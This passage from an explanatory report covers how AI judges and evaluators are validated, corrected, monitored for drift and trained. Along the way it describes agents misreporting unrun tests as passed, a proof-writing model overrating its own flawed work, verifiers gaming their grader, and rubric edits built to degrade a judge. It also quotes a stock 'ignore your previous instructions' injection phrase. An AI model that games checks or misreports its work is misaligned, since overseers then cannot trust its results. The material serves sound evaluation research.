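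A developer should first repeat the original request several times to isolate the effect of changing it. If the verdict changes in 8 percent of exact repeats and 10 percent of reworded requests, the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

#### What a stable verdict can hide

A judge can reach the same verdict every time while giving different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model evaluated every text 90 times. The pass or fail verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time, but the stated reasons often did not. When a judge checked that a review had at most 200 words, its most common word count appeared in only 19 percent of its answers. It might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times.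 Such miscounts don't affect the verdict when the true count is 150, but they would make the judge unreliable on a text of 198 or 205 words. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check anything countable.

Reasons were much more consistent when a judge had to find specific items, such as two skills from a list. For tone, the reasons agreed between 35 and 83 percent of the time. Some of that variation is probably harmless, because a judge can cite different sentences from the same friendly letter and be right each time.

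The experiment also shows that kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every verdict is the same. On one check, a judge's repeated verdicts agreed 99.8 percent of the time, but the version of kappa for several raters was only 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which in this case was nearly complete, so a handful of exceptions lowered the score sharply.

Shergadwala did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. No stability test can, because a judge that approves every output will give the same verdict when a developer rewords, reformats or repeats the work. Stability tests quickly identify judges that are unfit for use, but developers still need to test the remaining judges on outputs with known faults.

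### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once a developer has measured t and f, they can also correct the results of an imperfect judge. As explained earlier, a judge accepts a share a = tc + f(1 − c) of the work, where c is the share that is really correct. Solving for c gives

c = (a − f) / (t − f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, if the judge accepts 72 percent of the work, the estimated share of correct work is (0.72 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 70 percent. If it accepts 48 percent, the estimate is 30 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

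The correction improves the estimate of the overall pass rate, but it cannot identify which accepted outputs are wrong. It also becomes unreliable when t and f are close, because the judge's verdicts then carry little information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that detected only about one in five fault patterns. If such a judge reports no faults, a developer cannot use the formula to determine whether there are none or many.

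#### How many labels it takes

The estimate of 70 percent is only as good as the measurements of t and f. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out a small adjustment, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + c²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − c)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (t − f),

where n is the number of outputs the judge evaluated, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs that people labelled to measure t and f.

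Suppose people labelled 100 outputs, 70 correct and 30 wrong, and the judge then evaluated a very large number of new ones. The first term under the root is close to zero, and the other two are each about 0.00063. The margin is then 1.96 × √0.00126/0.6, or about 12 points, so the true share of correct work could plausibly be between 58 and 82 percent. Evaluating more outputs with the judge would not narrow the margin, and halving it would take about four times as many human labels.

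The judge may not be worth using for this purpose. If the 100 labelled outputs were a random sample of the worker's output, the developer could use the 70 percent that people marked as correct as the estimate. Its margin would be about 9 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues find that a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong work must be right at least 85 percent of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

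It is also possible to combine the two sources. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the share of labelled outputs that people marked as correct and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

c = y + λ(a − a_L),

where y is the share that people marked as correct, a_L is the share of the same labelled outputs that the judge accepts, a is the share of all outputs that it accepts, and λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. In the example, the best λ is about 0.63. If the judge accepts 72 percent of the labelled outputs and 75 percent of all outputs, the estimate rises from 70 to about 72 percent.

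| How the developer uses 100 labels | Approximate margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9 points |
| Measure t and f, then correct the judge's pass rate | ±12 points |
| Human labels, adjusted with the judge's verdicts | ±7 points |

The combined method does best here. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero, and only the human labels are left. However, the method needs human labels on output from the worker under test. The Rogan-Gladen formula can reuse older labels even if the new worker is much better or worse, as long as t and f are the same for both workers.

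#### When the correction makes things worse

That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same t and f widened this false gap to 33 points. The interval around the corrected figure excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

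The correction failed because the judge was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Prediction-powered inference, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler concludes that all estimates deserve caution when a judge is this poor, and that a report should state each model's t, f and J with their uncertainty, and whether the models shared labels.

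*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 different ones, and the study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled pairs came from comparisons that involved AI reviews, so the study assumed that the rates also held when both reviewers were human. The paper describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

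Small differences between workers can also depend on very few labels. In an experiment described in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of the 600 labels would have erased the difference between two conditions, while erasing another difference would have taken 50 changes. Counting how many labels would have to change to erase a difference is a simple check a developer can make before announcing that one worker is better than another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) is a reminder that t and f are specific to one judge and should be measured again when that judge is replaced.

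### Whether checking a judge requires a better judge

If a judge needs checking, whoever checks it seems to need checking too, and so on without end. This objection to checking judges is strongest when the checker is another model. Jain and colleagues found that 26 percent of the invalid feedback on students' programs got past all 14 of their judges, so a fifteenth model might have missed it too.

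An evaluator can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking a benchmark of paired sentences, where one sentence in each pair should be better. On the English benchmark, the models agreed with the human majority at least as often as a panel of five people did. But a panel of models flagged only 1.7 percent of the pairs as faulty, when 5.5 percent were. No model or panel of models was better than a single human judge at finding faulty pairs.

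One reply is that the checker only has to be more reliable than the judge on a small number of cases. A person who spends 12 minutes on one criterion, with the full record and a second person's label to compare, can be more accurate than a judge that reads thousands of records quickly. The same person would be a poor replacement for the judge, because spending 12 minutes on every output would take too long.

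A developer can also test an evaluator on cases where the correct verdict is known in advance. For example, anyone can delete a required citation from a good report without special expertise, and an evaluator that still passes the report has made an error. But planted faults, as noted earlier, may be easier to spot than the ones workers make. In other cases, the outcome shows whether a verdict was right. If a program crashes, or a booking is missing from the airline's system, anyone who approved the work was wrong.

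These replies do not cover every case. GPT-5.4 already scored higher on coding records than one of the two groups of people who labelled them. As judges improve, more of their apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key, and a simple comparison with human labels will make the best judges look worse than they are. Developers can recheck the cases where a strong judge disagrees with the key, as Wei and colleagues did with their checking programs, but this will not reveal errors that the judge and the labellers share. For work such as a long-term forecast or an original research plan, there may be no outcome to check for years and nobody who can say with confidence whether the evaluator was right.

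## Criteria and judges that change or go out of date

An evaluator's measured error rates can stop being accurate. Suppose an evaluator accepted 72 percent of a worker's output in June but accepts only 58 percent in December. The worker may have become worse, or its tasks harder. But scores like this, and an evaluator's agreement with people, can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the worker:

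| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The facts, but not the criterion | A project has adopted a new way of recording errors, but the rubric still requires the old one |
| What people want | After reading fifty reports, a team decides that every report should discuss costs |
| The wording of the rubric | Someone changes "explains the main risks" to "explains every risk" |
| The judge model | The provider replaces the model with a newer version |

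An outdated rubric and a judge that has gotten worse need different fixes. Rewriting the rubric won't fix a judge that can no longer tell good work from bad, and restoring the old judge won't help if the rubric describes code that no longer exists.

### Criteria that no longer match the facts

A *stale criterion* is one that remains in force after the code, facts or goals it describes have changed. Most of the evidence comes from instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`.

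Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might specify `print` for progress messages when every module used Python's logging library. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. Across 16 kinds of choice, each convention was outdated in some projects and current in others, so a model's general preference for logging, say, could not explain the results.

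The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 replies, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take control of an agent. As a side effect, the model gives an outdated line about `print` more weight than the current code.

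The remedy was a one-sentence instruction in the user's instruction file to follow the existing code whenever the documentation conflicted with it, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and both reported conflicts in every run.

That sentence works only when the file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. Sometimes the code needs to change instead. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others. The code already violated 33 of them (18 percent) on the day they were written, and several described a migration the team had not finished. In one file, a rule prohibited agents from importing a user-interface library that the team was removing. The code contained 132 such imports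 at the time and 74 later. An agent that always gave the code precedence might have added more. Whoever writes such a rule should therefore note that old code does not comply yet but new code must.

#### What an outdated line costs

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three lines that had become outdated in active software projects. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

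| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed a line when their task led them to it. They nearly always ran the test command because every fix needed testing, but no task required the file in the third row. Removing the procedure was less effective than correcting it because some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

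The agents fixed nearly every bug whichever version of the line they had, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem. The extra work was modest. Sonnet 5.5 used 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the correct one, and even this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The test command had a more serious effect on checking. The tests had moved to another folder, so the command ran none. The agents also passed its output through a second program that displays only part of it, so the computer reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, the first check of the fix ran no tests. A harness that relied on the reported status would have recorded those checks as passed. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest treating "no tests ran" as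 a failure and warning about any path in an instruction file that does not exist, though they tested neither safeguard.

The agents found the right path in 130 of the 133 runs in which they had used the outdated one. They mentioned the faulty line in only 21 final replies and did not correct the file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would have the same problem.

#### How common outdated lines are

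Treude and Baltes, whose work Mehtiyev and colleagues cite, ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and found possibly outdated references to code in 23.0 percent of them. Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that most individual references are correct. They could not find 5.3 percent of the 41,090 files and folders named in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2 percent of the references were real errors. The other missing references were mostly examples or paths that did not refer to the repository.

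The two results are compatible because a repository counts as affected if it has even one bad reference. If each reference has a 2.2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a file with nine references has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.978⁹) of containing at least one error.

Developers or their agents tend to fix outdated references in instruction files immediately or leave them for a long time. They fixed 61 percent of these references, mostly in the same change that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The best time to check an instruction file is therefore when a change moves or deletes something it mentions.

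#### Whether evaluators enforce stale criteria

These experiments tested workers, but an evaluator that reads the same file may behave similarly, because it also receives the rules in a file such as `REVIEW.md` as instructions. It would then reject a worker that followed the current code and accept one that followed the outdated rule. If the worker reads the same file, the two will agree, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

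More direct tests suggest that an evaluator might also ignore the rule. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a judge assessed the same replies to health questions against a criterion and then against its reverse. The verdict should have flipped each time, but it did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for replies from one model and 32.2 percent for replies from another. A separate test kept the criterion but replaced a reply written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, and the verdict flipped in 37.7 percent of cases. This judge would often fail to change its verdict after a stale criterion was corrected, and it would also miss many faults under a current one.

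However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites. Stronger judges follow criteria more reliably, but Peng and colleagues describe one that accepted English text when the criterion required Chinese, because the user had written in English.

None of these studies gave a strong evaluator a clear criterion that was once correct but had gone out of date. Xu and Wu's projects could be used to test this. Experimenters would give an evaluator two versions of the same feature, one matching the instruction file and the other matching the code, and record which it accepted.

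#### How OpenAI reorganised its documentation

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team's instructions to its agents went out of date while Codex wrote all of a product's code, tests and documentation, about a million lines in five months. At first the team kept all its guidance in one large `AGENTS.md`, which became a "graveyard of stale rules". Agents couldn't tell which rules still applied, and people stopped maintaining the file. It also took up space in the context window that the agents needed for the task and the code.

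The team replaced it with an `AGENTS.md` of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications. Ordinary programs check that these documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. An agent also looks regularly for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check whose error message gives the agent instructions for fixing the problem.

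Lopopolo gives no measurements of how much this helped. The approach also depends on agents opening the documents in the index, and some reviewers don't. A program can check that a file exists, but not whether a rule such as "keep functions simple" still reflects what the team wants.

The agent that repairs documentation also has to decide whether the document or the code is wrong. If it always changed the document, workers could remove a standard by violating it often enough. A person should therefore approve its changes to an evaluator's criteria, as with any other edit to the rules.

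### People who revise what they want

People may also change their criteria even when nothing in the outside world has changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift*. They built EvalGen, a program that helps developers create automatic evaluators. It suggests criteria, writes several checks for each one, and has the developer mark sample outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

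Nine professional developers who tried EvalGen needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. They kept refining the criteria as they graded more outputs, and even changed earlier grades, so grading some outputs first did not settle the criteria. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging some outputs.

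Similar changes appeared in two later studies. Participants in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), which tested a tool called EvalAssist, revised their criteria from one evaluation to the next. Their final versions varied widely in detail, scales, examples and exclusions. Some revisions may have had little to do with what the participants wanted. Participants could not see exactly how the tool prompted its judge, and the study suggests that some added instructions to compensate.

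*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both people and models refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It asks whether such changes are real discoveries or just reactions to the outputs people happened to see. For example, if three early reports include a confusing chart, someone may add a criterion about charts that has little value for the next hundred reports.

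A team can test a revised criterion by applying the old and new versions to outputs that nobody used when revising it. Someone who took no part in the revision can then judge which set of verdicts is more useful. If the new version improves only the verdicts on the examples used in the revision, the team has probably fitted the criterion too closely to them.

Criteria drift can also make an evaluator look less accurate. Suppose an evaluator matches every label in an answer key of 100 reports, 70 of them passing. The team then decides that reports must discuss costs, and 10 of the passing reports don't. Under the new standard, the evaluator agrees with people on only 90 reports, and its false acceptance rate is 25 percent (10 of the 40 reports that should now fail), although its verdicts haven't changed. To correct this, the team has to update both the evaluator's rubric and the answer key.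 If it updates only the rubric, the evaluator will seem to make ten mistakes when it applies the current standard correctly.

### Edits to the rubric

After people revise their criteria, someone usually edits the rubric. The team may test the new wording on labelled examples and adopt it if the evaluator agrees with people at least as often as before. But an edit that passes this test can still make the evaluator worse on other work.

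Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this *rubric-induced preference drift*. They define it for a judge that chooses the better of two answers. Let Agr(R, D) be the share of pairs in a dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, makes the same choice as a fixed reference, such as human labels. An edit that changes R to R′ causes drift if it meets two conditions:

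Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε

Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

The benchmark is the set of examples used to approve the edit, and the target is the other kind of work the team will use the judge for. The small tolerance ε is the most agreement the edit may lose on the benchmark, and τ is the smallest loss on the target that counts as drift. With ε = 1 point and τ = 5 points, an edit that raises agreement from 80 to 81 percent on the benchmark but lowers it from 78 to 70 percent on the target would count as drift.

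For example, a team might add "prefer the more complete answer" to its judge's instructions because the judge has been favouring curt replies. With the new wording, the judge may agree better with people on ordinary questions. But when a user asks for something dangerous, people may prefer a brief refusal to a complete answer, and a benchmark of ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, edits that passed validation reduced accuracy on the target data by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and 27.9 percent for harmlessness. The effect carried over to models trained on the judge's choices. Adding examples to the prompt, combining several judges and validating on several benchmarks each reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

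These figures are not typical of ordinary editing, because Ding and colleagues chose edits to pass validation and do harm elsewhere. But such edits can read naturally, and *When Rubrics Backfire*, which reports the same finding, says that overall scores may not reveal the drift. A team can guard against the drift by labelling some examples from every kind of work the judge will assess and comparing the old and new rubrics on each kind separately.

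This takes a fair number of labels. Suppose a team tests an edit on 200 target examples, and it turns 25 correct verdicts wrong and 6 wrong verdicts right. The net loss is 19 verdicts, or 9.5 points. The verdicts that changed make up 31/200 = 0.155 of the total, so the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √((0.155 − 0.095²)/200) = 0.053.

The real loss is therefore probably between 4 and 15 points. With only 50 examples and the same proportions, the margin would be almost 11 points, and the team could not tell whether the edit had done any harm.

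### A new version of the judge

Teams often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and may assume that the newer one is better, or at least stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, tested whether newer judges are better by having eight judges assess the same answers from four datasets. Four were successive sizes of Qwen3, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2.

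*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared each judge with the next one in its series, in 18 comparisons on three of the datasets. Only two showed a clear improvement after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and on one dataset accuracy rose from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. The MiniMax releases never differed clearly from their predecessors. The more accurate judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

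An average can also stay almost the same while individual verdicts change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for a piece of work x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) contains the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each, b is a constant, and g turns the result into the final score.

Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while proposal B gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.9. A new judge could differ in three ways:

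| Change | Scores for A and B | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The constant b falls by 1 | 5.8 and 4.9 | Lower the pass mark by 1 |
| The weights w become 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 and 6.8 | Score everything again or keep the old judge |
| The function g becomes flat | 6 and 6 | Do not use the new judge for this task |

Changing the pass mark cannot restore the original order once A and B have swapped places, and the flat scores do not show which is better.

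Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three pairs of models whose exact versions they could keep fixed. Each judge scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations, then the share of the top 30 percent of proposals that changed when the new judge replaced the old one. Some of that turnover was noise, because the same version also selected different proposals when run twice. The last column shows how much the turnover exceeded this noise, in percentage points.

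| Replacement | Average score | Top 30 percent replaced | Beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 |

Two of the three newer judges were more lenient, and the small fall for Gemma could be chance, so newer judges are not always stricter. Giving the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the differences, so it seems unlikely that they arise only because the newer models know more about the proposals.

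The new version of Gemma scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did and strong ones 0.43 higher, shifts that partly cancel out in its average. On a smaller test set, it also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better. Its different ranking may therefore be an improvement, but a pass mark chosen for the old version would no longer mean the same thing.

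The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed anything wrong. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences between scores. The same model did not have this problem with code reviews, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the failure.

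Zhang and Yang propose detecting such changes early by testing a new judge on a small set of work of known quality, which takes about 200 model calls. The developer first checks whether most scores have become identical, then whether the ranking has changed more than noise would explain, and finally whether the scores have simply moved up or down.

Zhang and Yang tried this test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It indicated that the new judge was stricter but could still distinguish good work from bad, and a larger sample supported this. But the small test underestimated how often the two versions disagreed on whether an item met the pass mark. They disagreed on 12.5 percent of the test cases and 33 percent of the larger sample. Adjusting the new judge's scores reduced disagreement in the larger sample to 19 percent. Zhang and Yang chose their cut-offs after seeing results from the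 first three replacements, so the cut-offs may need changing for other judges.

### Finding out what changed

A developer who expects the judge to be replaced can prepare for it, but a provider may change a model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. The developer sets aside a fixed group of outputs with human labels and regularly has the current judge score some of them again. If the scores move away from the human labels, a change in the worker can't be the cause, because these outputs stay the same.

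The scores also vary by chance, so Li keeps a running total for each criterion. If y is the judge's score for a saved output and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = (y − h + 1)/2.

A gap of 0.5 means that the two scores agree. Let q be the average gap before monitoring begins. To detect a stricter judge, the total starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g),

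where λ controls how strongly the total responds. A second total uses the opposite sign to detect a more lenient judge. If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the total has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. With five criteria and two totals for each, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge becomes stricter by 0.1, so that the average gap falls to 0.45. If every gap equaled this average, each score would multiply the total by 1.05, and the total would reach 100 after 95 scores. If one saved output were scored for every five new ones, this would take 475 new outputs. The actual delay would vary because real scores vary.

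Li tested this with simulated streams of assistant replies. In one test, a different Gemini model replaced the judge partway through. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 saved outputs, but in only 4 with 50 outputs rechecked less often. In another test, the judge received a stricter prompt. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also contained a real decline in the worker. A simpler method ran an ordinary significance test after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed, because each test added another chance of a false alarm.

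Li's method separates changes in the worker from changes in the judge, but it can't be used to distinguish a new judge model from a new prompt or rubric, since both affect the scores of the saved outputs. It also depends on the human labels still being right. If the facts or people's wishes change, the judge may appear correct only because the labels are as outdated as its rubric.

#### Changing one thing at a time

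To separate all these causes, a developer needs saved outputs and the ability to rerun old versions of the evaluation. For the fall from 72 to 58 percent described at the start, the procedure would be:

1. Run the June judge and June rubric on the June outputs again. Any verdicts that change are noise.
2. Change only the judge, to the December version.
3. Restore the June judge and change only the rubric.
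4. Use both the December judge and the December rubric on the June outputs, because the two changes may affect each other.
5. Use the December judge and rubric on the December outputs.

The results might look like this:

| Outputs | Rubric | Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | June | June | 72% |
| June | June | December | 66% |
| June | December | June | 70% |
| June | December | December | 62% |
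| December | December | December | 58% |

The new judge alone lowers the acceptance rate by 6 points, and the new rubric alone lowers it by 2. Together they lower it by 10, so their interaction accounts for another 2 points. The remaining 4 points come from the new outputs. The worker may have gotten worse, the tasks may have gotten harder, or an outdated criterion may be rejecting good work. The developer should count changed verdicts as well as compare percentages, because ten new rejections and ten new acceptances would leave the total the same.

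People also have to label the June outputs again, without seeing their old labels, because rerunning the evaluator can't show whether the criteria have gone out of date or people's wishes have changed. They label the outputs once using the facts as of June and once using the facts as of December. For a coding task, this means checking the same work against the June and December versions of the repository.

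| Labels using June's facts | Labels using December's facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Neither the facts nor people's wishes have changed in a way that matters |
| Same as before | Different | The facts have changed |
| Different | Different in the same way | People want something different |

If the two new sets of labels differ from the old ones in different ways, both causes may be involved. Some differences will be ordinary disagreement, so it helps to know how often the same people give different labels when they label unchanged work twice. If the facts have changed and the rubric still describes the old ones, that criterion is out of date.

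For these comparisons, a developer has to keep the scores, the outputs and evidence the evaluator was given, the exact rubric and prompt, and the judge's version and settings. The record should also include the human labels, with their dates and the rubric version they followed, as well as the judge's raw answers and how the harness handled any it could not parse. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the harness had counted unparseable first-round answers as votes for answer A and had not saved the originals, so nobody could tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

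The old judge may no longer be available when the developer needs it. If the provider announces that it will withdraw the old judge's model, the developer should run both judges on the same outputs while both are available. Otherwise, the developer can still compare the new judge's verdicts with the old ones, but cannot find out how the old judge would have applied a new rubric.

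## Training evaluators and training against them

The evaluators described so far get their standard from a prompt or a file. A developer can also train a standard into an evaluator by giving a model work that experts have graded and rewarding it when its verdicts match theirs. The trained evaluator may still read a rubric, but it learns from the examples how experts apply the rubric.

OpenAI took an early step in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticism of code. As *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) explains, OpenAI trained it with human feedback and used a second model, the reward model, to score its critiques. A critic can fail by missing faults or by inventing them. To balance the two, OpenAI sampled 28 critiques of each piece of work and picked the one with the highest value of

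reward model's score + λ × number of highlighted passages.

A larger λ favours critiques that point to more problems. The search produced longer, more thorough critiques with fewer invented faults and trivial complaints.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader of proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek included the penalty for invented faults in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, list its faults and score it. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error.

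The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs and refine them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier's first reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the answer contains both a list of faults and a score, and 0 otherwise. For a proof that deserves 0.5, a verifier that gives 0.5 earns 1, and one that gives 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

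This reward ignores the list of faults. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, cite a fault that isn't there, and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on these grades and multiplied the reward by its verdict:

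R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

Because the terms multiply, an analysis that the meta-verifier grades 0 now earns nothing, even if the score is right.

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier was trained to get high grades from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce what the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than better analyses. Having experts grade analyses from before and after the training would show how much.

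#### Rewarding a worker for admitting faults

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. When this worker had to write and check a proof in one answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults, much like the coding agents that overrated their own programs. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

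reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-analysis.

The table shows the most a worker can earn in five cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Worker's score for itself | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A worker always receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, provided the verifier detects the fault. If the verifier misses it, a worker that wrongly claims a perfect proof receives the full reward of 1.00.

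As the worker improved, its remaining faults became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human graders:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. In other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

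Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure. Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But if the verifier never detects a fault, the procedure labels the proof correct and the next verifier learns to accept it.

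Experts who graded the final system's contest work found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its own checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. These results are better evidence that the verifier works than the meta-verifier's grades are, but the system also used a great deal of computation, and the results don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

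Work in 2026 has applied similar training to code, where programs can supply some of the labels. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a coder and a critic share one underlying model and train together on rewards from running the code. The pair beat several other training and review methods on eight benchmark measures. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier to judge the full record of a coding agent's work, and reports that in preliminary tests the verifier got much better at telling good runs from bad ones.

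### How verdicts on criteria become a reward

For the many tasks that have neither a program to check the result nor experts to grade thousands of examples, developers often have a judge check each answer against a rubric and use the score as the reward. Most use the weighted sum described earlier, in which a fault subtracts points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues instead give points for avoiding the fault. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for telling the patient to see a doctor, 1 for advice on drinking water, and −2 for a false statement. An answer that tells the patient to see a doctor, omits the advice on water and contains no false statement scores 3/4 = 0.75 by the first method and (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83 by the second.

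The usual training method then compares several answers to the same prompt. If an answer's reward is R, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer's *advantage* is

A = (R − μ)/σ.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

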